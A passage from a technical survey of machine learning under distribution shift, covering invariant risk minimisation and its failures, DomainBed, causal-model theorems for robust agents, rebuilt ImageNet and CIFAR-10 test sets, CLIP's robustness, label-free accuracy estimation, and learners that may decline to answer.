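If the slope is not zero, the model could do better in that environment by being more or less confident. With the usual logarithmic loss, a rule that follows colour with 85% confidence has a total loss of about 0.85 over the two training environments, while a rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a loss of about 1.12. But the slopes for the colour rule are 0.087 and −0.087, which adds a penalty of about 0.015λ. The shape rule has no penalty, so its loss plus penalty is lower than the colour rule's once λ is above about 19.

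IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. A rule that ignores colour can reach at most 75%.

### How invariant risk minimisation fails

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can miss a stable feature. The paper includes a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is not, the reverse of the original. The two versions are the same problem in the abstract, but IRM's failures were clearer in the reversed one.

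Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship varies for d unstable features. Each feature is normally distributed, and the learner has unlimited data from each of E environments. If the input is a linear mixture of the features and the representation is also linear, IRM finds the right predictor when E is greater than d, apart from degenerate cases. When E is d or less and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the best solution under IRM's objective uses unstable features.

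Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two unstable features each have a variance of 1. For cases labelled +1, their averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For cases labelled −1, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum averages 4 for positive cases in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. If both averages for positive cases are −2 in a third environment, that classifier tends to predict the wrong label. With 100 unstable features, the learner would need 101 environments to exclude every such combination.

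Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more serious result for nonlinear representations. They constructed a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinary trained model everywhere else. The predictor has the same structure as "grue", with distance from the training data in place of the date. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million, and its IRM penalty is tiny. In an environment far from the training ones, it relies on the unstable features for almost every input, so nearly all its predictions are wrong if the relationship between those features and the label has reversed strongly enough.

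The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not prove that training will find it. It also shows that a near-zero penalty guarantees nothing about distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments were varied enough to cover the possible ones, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared nine of them on seven image collections. They held out each environment in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. They trained 45,900 networks in total, counting every choice of settings.

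Every method has settings, such as IRM's λ, that a user has to choose without seeing the hidden environment. The researchers tried two ways to do this. One keeps the settings that do best on new data from the training environments. The other leaves out each training environment in turn and keeps the settings that do best on the ones left out. For comparison, the researchers also chose settings using data from the hidden environment, which a real user would not have. The table shows average accuracy for five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD both make the distribution of features similar across environments.

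| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen by leaving one out | Settings chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

None of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was because they used a larger network, randomly varied the training images and tuned the settings carefully.

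Results on Colored MNIST show why the settings are difficult to choose. When the researchers chose them on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the choices of hidden environment. When they chose them on the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Using colour improves accuracy on the training environments, so choosing settings there tends to select ones under which IRM also uses colour. On the other six collections, IRM scored on average 1.8 percentage points lower than ordinary training, even with settings chosen on the hidden environment.

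DomainBed is strong evidence that these methods did not help on typical image benchmarks, but weaker evidence about whether they help with shortcuts. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look, such as photographs versus cartoons, and a picture's correct label probably stays the same. A method that works by detecting changes in how features relate to labels may therefore have little to detect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether a network that has seen only realistic pictures should be expected to recognise cartoons.

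Later work has not clearly changed the picture. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) showed that IRM and several later methods all make the loss respond similarly across environments to changes in the classifier's weights. Its own method, which combines these approaches, matched the best existing ones on some of the DomainBed datasets. It also did better than ordinary training on the groups with the lowest accuracy.

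Chen and colleagues' error bound assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. They argue that this generally holds, because a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But the training environments must be of the right kinds. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no mixture of the two resembles a test environment where it is correct 10% of the time.

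### Does robustness require a causal model?

Invariant prediction uses causal ideas to make models robust. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict the effects of changing one of them.

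An agent's regret is the difference between the average utility it achieves and the most it could have achieved. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the environment, as when a classifier labels an image.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment's variables.
- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause.
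- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its regret is low after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.

For almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's choices are then enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, but when regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it and weak causal links may be missing. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average.

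The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a lawn is wet and 0 otherwise. With probability q someone turns on a sprinkler, and otherwise someone dries the lawn. If the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time, the lawn is wet with probability 0.8q, so the best prediction changes from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the probability that the sprinkler wets the lawn. Repeating this with the sprinkler off shows whether the sprinkler makes any difference.

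Data from a single environment are usually compatible with several causal graphs. For example, the same joint distribution of X and Y can arise whether X causes Y or Y causes X. So no training method can guarantee low regret after every intervention without further assumptions or data from other environments.

The theorem's standard of robustness is much stricter than the one behind IRM. A network that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every version of Colored MNIST, without any information about how the digits were coloured. But an agent given the information that colour is right 90% of the time can reach 90% accuracy by following it, and if colour is right only 10% of the time, an agent given that information can do equally well by choosing the opposite label. The shape-only network therefore has a regret of 15 percentage points in both environments, and the theorem does not require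 it to have an accurate causal model.

The last assumption covers interventions on every variable, including those the agent cannot observe, and few real systems, if any, come close to meeting it. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much. The theorem also leaves out shifts that are not naturally described as interventions, such as a change in which patients a hospital selects for scanning.

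Another objection is that "learned" is the wrong word, because the theorem shows that an observer could work out a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains one in any recognisable form. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. Researchers have to examine a network to find out what it represents. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards outside its training distribution.

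The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment also matters, since many agents act to change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar theorem for agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action is an exception, because it can act optimally without learning the probabilities with which its actions change the world.

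## Measuring how much accuracy is lost on new data (from 2018)

Colored MNIST is designed so that a model relying on colour fails. New data usually differ from the training data in less extreme ways, so a model might lose very little accuracy on them. From 2018, several groups measured the drop in accuracy by testing many existing models on newly collected data.

### Rebuilt test sets

The mildest such test repeats the procedure that produced the original data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for the CIFAR-10 test images in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of networks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they added ImageNet and tested more models. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000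 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: VGG, an older network | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an earlier method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: best network on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |

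With 10,000 images, chance explains a difference of about one point at most. The newest models lost less accuracy than the older ones. This is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had fitted their models to the original test images by spending a decade choosing models by their scores on them. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection. Each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet to about 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

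Recht and colleagues suspected that the images caused the loss of accuracy. To build ImageNet, its makers showed paid online workers grids of pictures and asked them to click on the ones showing a given object, such as a throne. The share of workers who click on a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labeled versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidate pictures.

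| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the first version seemed the fair comparison, and it became the standard one, known as ImageNetV2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it wasn't fair, because about ten workers per picture give only a noisy measurement of that frequency.

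Suppose 90% of workers recognise a clear picture and 60% recognise an unclear one. Of the original test images, 90% are clear, but only 30% of the new candidates are. If 8 out of 10 workers selected a picture from the original test, it is almost certainly clear, and its expected true selection frequency is 88%. If 8 out of 10 selected a picture from the new candidates, it is more likely to be an unclear picture that was selected unusually often by chance, and its expected true frequency is 72%. Because of this noise, matching pictures from the two sources by their measured frequency of 80% puts harder pictures into the new test.

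Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The advantage of newer models also disappeared, since the corrected slope was 1.01 instead of 1.13. The correction depends on a statistical model of the workers, but the bias also appeared in Recht and colleagues' own data, where using five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

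Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet probably came from the new pictures being harder. That is still a real loss under a small shift, because the difference in difficulty was too slight for the people who built the test to notice, yet it lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation. Many pictures show several objects, but the usual score counts only one label as correct. Across 315 models, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points under the usual score. When they accepted any valid label, it ranged from 0 to 11 points and was below one point for 78 models. They found several valid labels for about 48% of the new images but only 16% of the original ones. However, different teams had relabelled the two sets. An earlier study that checked 1,000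 images from each set found several valid labels for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the original ones. That difference is too small to explain much of the gap, so part of the improvement may come from more generous relabelling of the new images.

### ObjectNet and WILDS

Other test sets contain larger shifts. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected pictures with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. In ordinary collections these are correlated with the label, so a model can use them as shortcuts. Models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. Some of ObjectNet's labels are questionable, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for this.

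Randomising the background deliberately removes a pattern that most real pictures have. WILDS, a set of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), instead uses shifts that arise in applications. Some of its tests use sources that are absent from the training data. For example, a model trained to identify animals in pictures from some automatic cameras is tested on pictures from cameras elsewhere, and a tumour detector is tested on tissue from a new hospital. Other tests change the mix of groups, as when a filter for toxic comments has to work for comments that mention each of several demographic groups. The satellite task combines both kinds of shift. Models are trained to recognise land use in older images, then tested on later ones and scored on the region where they are least accurate. In one example, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

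Koh and colleagues found that, as in DomainBed, existing methods for handling shifts did not close the performance gaps. But they included in WILDS only datasets on which a shift clearly reduced performance. They examined and left out real shifts that did little harm, including some in product and restaurant reviews and in images for self-driving cars. WILDS is therefore good for testing remedies, but not for estimating how often shifts are harmful in practice.

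### Accuracy on the line

The models in the rebuilt ImageNet test lost accuracy in a very regular way, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same regularity in many other shifts. It plotted each model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on new cases from P. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a rebuilt version of that dataset, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The models included nearest-neighbour methods and random forests as well as neural networks. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

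The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

Two models from the table above are enough to draw an approximate line for ImageNet. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%, or 0.782 and 0.440 on the probit scale. AlexNet scored 56.5% and 44.0%, or 0.164 and −0.151. The line through these points is

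new = 0.955 × old − 0.307.

A version of VGG scored 74.2% on the original test, which is 0.650 on the probit scale. The line predicts 0.313 on the new test, or 62.3%, and the network scored 61.9%. The prediction is close even for a method without a neural network, which scored 35.1% on the original test. The line predicts 25% for it on the new test, and it scored 24.1%.

Taori and colleagues use such a line to separate robustness from general accuracy. If β(a) is the accuracy on Q that the line predicts for a model with accuracy a on P, the model's effective robustness is

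accuracy on Q − β(accuracy on P).

A new network that scores 78.3% on the original ImageNet test and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points, because the line predicts 67% on the new test. A network that scores 82.9% and 72.2% has no effective robustness, although it is more accurate on both tests.

They compared 204 ImageNet models and found that few were clearly above the line on natural shifts. Methods that protect against artificial noise or blur often gave no benefit. Adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test with neighbouring video frames, but they were still less accurate on those frames than ordinary networks. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but the best gains on new test sets were about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

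Bounds such as Ben-David's limit how far apart the two accuracies can be but not where each classifier falls within that limit, so they do not predict a line. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that does. Every picture has a difficulty t and every classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ converts a value on the probit scale back into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on it is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale this is a linear function of s, so classifiers' accuracies on two such test sets lie on a line when plotted against each other.

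The model assumes that one number describes everything a classifier can do, which is false when some classifiers rely on a shortcut and others don't. In the tumour task from WILDS, networks that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on the new one. The line also fits poorly for some artificial changes. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

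The line can even slope downwards, in which case choosing the model with the highest accuracy on P means choosing one that does badly on Q. In Colored MNIST, classifying by colour is more accurate than classifying by shape on the training data, but less accurate on the test data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect if the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the right answer, and those weights cause errors when the irrelevant features change.

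### Models trained on the web

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without any training on ImageNet. OpenAI compared the best version of CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
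|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The line above predicts 64.6% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is therefore about 5.5 points, more than any of the gains from extra data described above. Its lead is far larger on sketches and ObjectNet.

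One possible reason is that CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet, so it had not learned patterns specific to that dataset. Miller and colleagues found some support for this. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. But two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line, so this robustness depends on the test.

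Training on captions is another possible reason for CLIP's robustness. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues trained models on ImageNet photographs with the text that had accompanied them on Flickr, and these models were no more robust than ordinary ones. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images. But a varied collection from the web may include sketches, cartoons and objects at odd angles. If so, the tests were less new to CLIP than to ResNet-101.

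OpenAI had looked for near-copies of test images in its training data. Across 35 test sets, the median share of test images with near-copies was 2.2%, and removing them rarely changed the accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out simple memorisation as the main cause. But similar images could still have contributed, since a thousand sketches of other zebras would also help a model recognise a sketch of a zebra.

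Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran two stronger experiments with LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. In 2023 they removed the images most similar to the test images, until the remaining ones were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but kept most of its robustness. In 2024 they removed whole styles. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

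These results are compatible because the first experiment could leave many sketches in the training data, as long as none closely resembled a test sketch, while the second aimed to leave no sketches at all. Similarly, in the cyclone experiment, networks could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms in another, but not when the training data contained no strong storms.

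For a model like CLIP, "out-of-distribution" has no obvious meaning. Its P is some large part of the web, and OpenAI has not published the data. A sketch may be absent from the training data but similar to thousands of images in it, even if its style makes up a small share of P. Effective robustness is also hard to interpret, because the horizontal axis is supposed to show accuracy on P, and ImageNet accuracy does not measure that for CLIP. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues found that the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank when they compared models using several test sets that together covered the training data of all of them.

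### Predicting accuracy without labels

All these measurements need correct labels for the new data, which can be expensive. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from its behaviour on unlabelled inputs instead.

One group of methods uses confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of cases from P above it equals the model's accuracy on P. The share of cases from Q above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy on Q. For example, suppose a model is right on 90% of cases from P, and 90% of all cases from P have a confidence above 0.6. The threshold is then 0.6, and if only 70% of cases from Q are above it, the predicted accuracy on Q is 70%.

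Other methods compare models with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracies on P and Q lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer on P and Q tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can find the line from agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on Q from its accuracy on P.

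*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored how well each method ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a reversed ranking. The last column gives the number of methods that scored above 0.7.

| New data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
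| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Animal pictures from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions. Nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only four did on corrupted ImageNet images. On the X-rays, a hospital that picked a model by agreement would tend to pick one of the worse ones.

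Most blond people in the face pictures used for training are women, so the models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Models that learn the same shortcut are then confident and agree with each other when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on one category of picture at a time, without a strong shortcut, to check whether narrow groups were a problem in themselves. The methods did reasonably well, with average scores between 0.64 and 0.79.

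A more cautious approach estimates an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. In 2023, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed training a second model, a critic, to agree with the first on P and disagree with it as much as possible on Q. If the first model has an error of 5% on P, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of cases from P and 22% from Q, the estimated limit on Q is 5% + 22% − 2% = 25%, plus an allowance for sampling. The method assumes that the true labels are unlikely to differ from the first model's predictions more than the output of a critic trained to disagree with them.

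Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that where P and Q overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree on similar inputs. In their overlap-aware version, a classifier estimates how likely each new input is to have come from Q, and inputs that could equally have come from P count for less in the disagreement. The table shows results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods. A prediction is safe if the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted.

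| Method | Average error of the prediction | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Critic | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Overlap-aware critic | 11.9 points | 93% |

ATC's estimates are closest on average, but they are too high in 71% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased guess. The overlap-aware critic is more useful than the original one when a loose limit would cause problems. Its limit isn't quite a guarantee, though, because Mishra and Liu set the permitted rate of unsafe predictions at 1% and the actual rate was about 7%. For models trained with domain-adversarial methods, only 73% of the critic's predictions were safe. Those methods make P and Q look alike, so the critic measures a large overlap and predicts few errors, even when there are many.

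Both critics also assume that the joint error λ is zero, which a user cannot check without labels from Q. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the impossibility theorems. If Q's inputs never occur under P, a classifier with two possible answers could get all of them right or all of them wrong. Its confidence and its agreement with other models would be the same in both cases, so any label-free method would predict the same accuracy for both and be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in at least one.

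Labelling a few cases from Q avoids this problem. With about 40 labelled cases chosen at random, the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by 6.6 percentage points or less on average, whatever the shift. That is as good as ATC's average error in Mishra and Liu's tests.

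## Learners that may decline to answer (from 2020)

A learner that may decline to answer can pass unfamiliar cases to a person, so the impossibility theorems for shifted data do not apply to it directly. The idea goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but most of the theory assumed that new cases come from the same distribution P as the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first general guarantees for an arbitrary test distribution Q.

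Such a learner can err by accepting a case that it gets wrong or by rejecting one that it would have got right. The speech recogniser from the first section errs on 2% of adults' calls and 30% of children's, or 16% overall when half the callers are children. If it rejects all the children's calls, it answers only 1% of all calls wrongly, but it rejects another 35% that it would have recognised correctly.

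### Detection by confidence or density

The simplest detector rejects a case when the model's confidence is below some threshold. This fails when the model is highly confident on inputs far from its training data, or when it has learned a shortcut and is confidently wrong.

Another kind of detector estimates the density of the training inputs and rejects inputs where the density is low. In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be unlike any training input. If each input consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers, almost all inputs are about 10 from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion are within 5. The density is still highest at the centre, so the detector would accept an input there. Density also does not indicate which inputs the model gets wrong.

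Goldwasser and colleagues tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data both to classify and to decline. They trained it on handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters. One test mixed new lower-case examples with capitals. In another, half the test images were copies of a few images that a classifier had misread, with one pixel in each copy changed very slightly.

| Test letters | Rejected | Error rate |
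|---|---|---|
| New lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half lower-case, half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half lower-case, half repeated mistakes | 24.0% | 76.78% |

The last error rate is doubtful, because repeated mistakes can make up at most about 66% of the accepted letters in an even mixture. But the network clearly failed, since it rejected hardly more letters than in the first test. Any method that fixes its rejection rule before it sees the new cases has this weakness, because an adversary needs to find only one accepted mistake and repeat it. A new disease could have a similar effect by producing many similar scans that each look normal.

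Goldwasser and colleagues also trained a second classifier to distinguish the training letters from the unlabelled test letters, and rejected letters that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, this kept both kinds of error low in both tests.

### When unfamiliar inputs are recognisable

Out-of-distribution detection usually means recognising unfamiliar inputs without having seen any in training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best rule in its class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

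Overlap between the two distributions can make this impossible. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3. If 10% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, accepting everything between 1 and 2 gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting gives 45% and rejecting gives 5%. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they give no information about which choice is better.

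Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. This happens if the class has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible images is so large that meeting it is little help in practice.

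Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of learnability. In uniform learnability, a single sample size fixed in advance for a given accuracy and confidence is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. In non-uniform learnability, the learner always stops with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distributions, and there may be no limit that holds for all of them.

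Suppose that unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance of 1 from the region of familiar ones. The learner can accept everything within 1 of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it can collect examples until it rejects few familiar ones. If the familiar inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 100, about 150 examples reduce the average share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected to 5%. For an interval of length one million, it takes about 1.5 million examples. No single sample size is enough for every length, so the problem is only non-uniformly learnable, but it becomes uniformly learnable if the length is limited.

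The table gives their main results. A Hölder-continuous density is one that cannot change too abruptly.

| What the learner may assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the distributions has a Hölder-continuous density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
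| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more inputs | No, with two or more inputs |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and a density for familiar inputs | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have some of these helpful properties. That is plausible, but learnability in this sense can still require enormous samples. In the last row, the learner accepts only cases inside the convex hull of its training examples. With the 3,000 independent numbers and 1,000 examples from the section on extrapolation, it would reject at least 99.8% of familiar cases. A user also cannot check for a minimum gap using familiar data alone.

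### Selective learning with unlabelled new cases

Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. They assume that the same true rule labels both and belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. The share of cases from Q that it accepts and misclassifies must be small, and so must the share of cases from P that it rejects. They call this PQ learning. A fixed limit on rejections under Q would not make sense, because the learner may have to reject nearly everything if Q is very different from P.

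Their algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a rule h that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule in the class that also fits the training data but disagrees with h on as many of the new inputs as possible. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs, until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. The true rule is one of the candidates, so h's errors on the inputs not rejected make up at most a fraction ε of the new inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many other cases from P.

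In the papaya islands example, which papayas Rejectron accepts depends on the class of rules. The training papayas have a softness between 0 and 10, and those above 5 are tasty. On the third island, softness lies between 10 and 20. If every rule in the class is a single threshold, all the rules that fit the training data label these papayas tasty, so Rejectron accepts them all, even though they lie outside the support of P. If the class consists of intervals, the true rule might be "tasty between 5 and 12", and Rejectron rejects the papayas.

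With n examples from each distribution, the error on Q is at most 2e and the rejection rate on P at most e, with probability 1 − δ, where

e = √(8d log(2n)/n) + 8 log(16/δ)/n.

For d = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, these limits are about 6.4% and 3.2%. With a shift, the error falls as √(d/n), more slowly than the rate of roughly d/n without one, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better for some classes. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. On the second island, where softness lies between 1 and 11, that distance is 10%, so the learner rejects at most about 13% of papayas.

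The guarantee becomes much weaker if no rule is perfect. If the best rule may err on 2% of both P and Q, no learner can guarantee both an error on Q and a rejection rate on P below 5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known limit. Let a and b be the errors on P and Q of the rule with the smallest joint error, and let opt be the lowest error on P of any rule in the class. A learner that may reject a fraction r of cases from P can keep its error on Q below b + (a + opt)/r + ε. If a, b and opt are all 1%, the limit is 21% plus ε when r is 10%, and 11% plus ε when r is 20%.

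Computation is another obstacle, because Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule in its class with the fewest errors. When P can be any distribution, this kind of learning is probably intractable even for simple conjunctions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain faster algorithms by assuming that P's inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal.

Rejections may also fall mainly on groups that are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where this would be harmful, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

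### Accepting or rejecting a whole data set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject Q as a whole. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns either a classifier or the answer "reject". It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on Q.
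- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

A learner could satisfy soundness alone by rejecting everything. Completeness still allows the learner to reject a harmless shift, such as the one on the third papaya island. When no rule is perfect, a sound learner may have an error of up to ε plus a constant multiple of the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

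Testing directly whether P and Q have the same distribution of inputs can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. But a learner only has to detect differences that could affect its answers. A halfspace, for example, is a rule that answers 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If the boundary passes through the origin, enough training data determines its direction to within a small angle. The halfspaces that are still possible then give different answers only in a thin wedge, so the learner can check how many of Q's inputs fall there.

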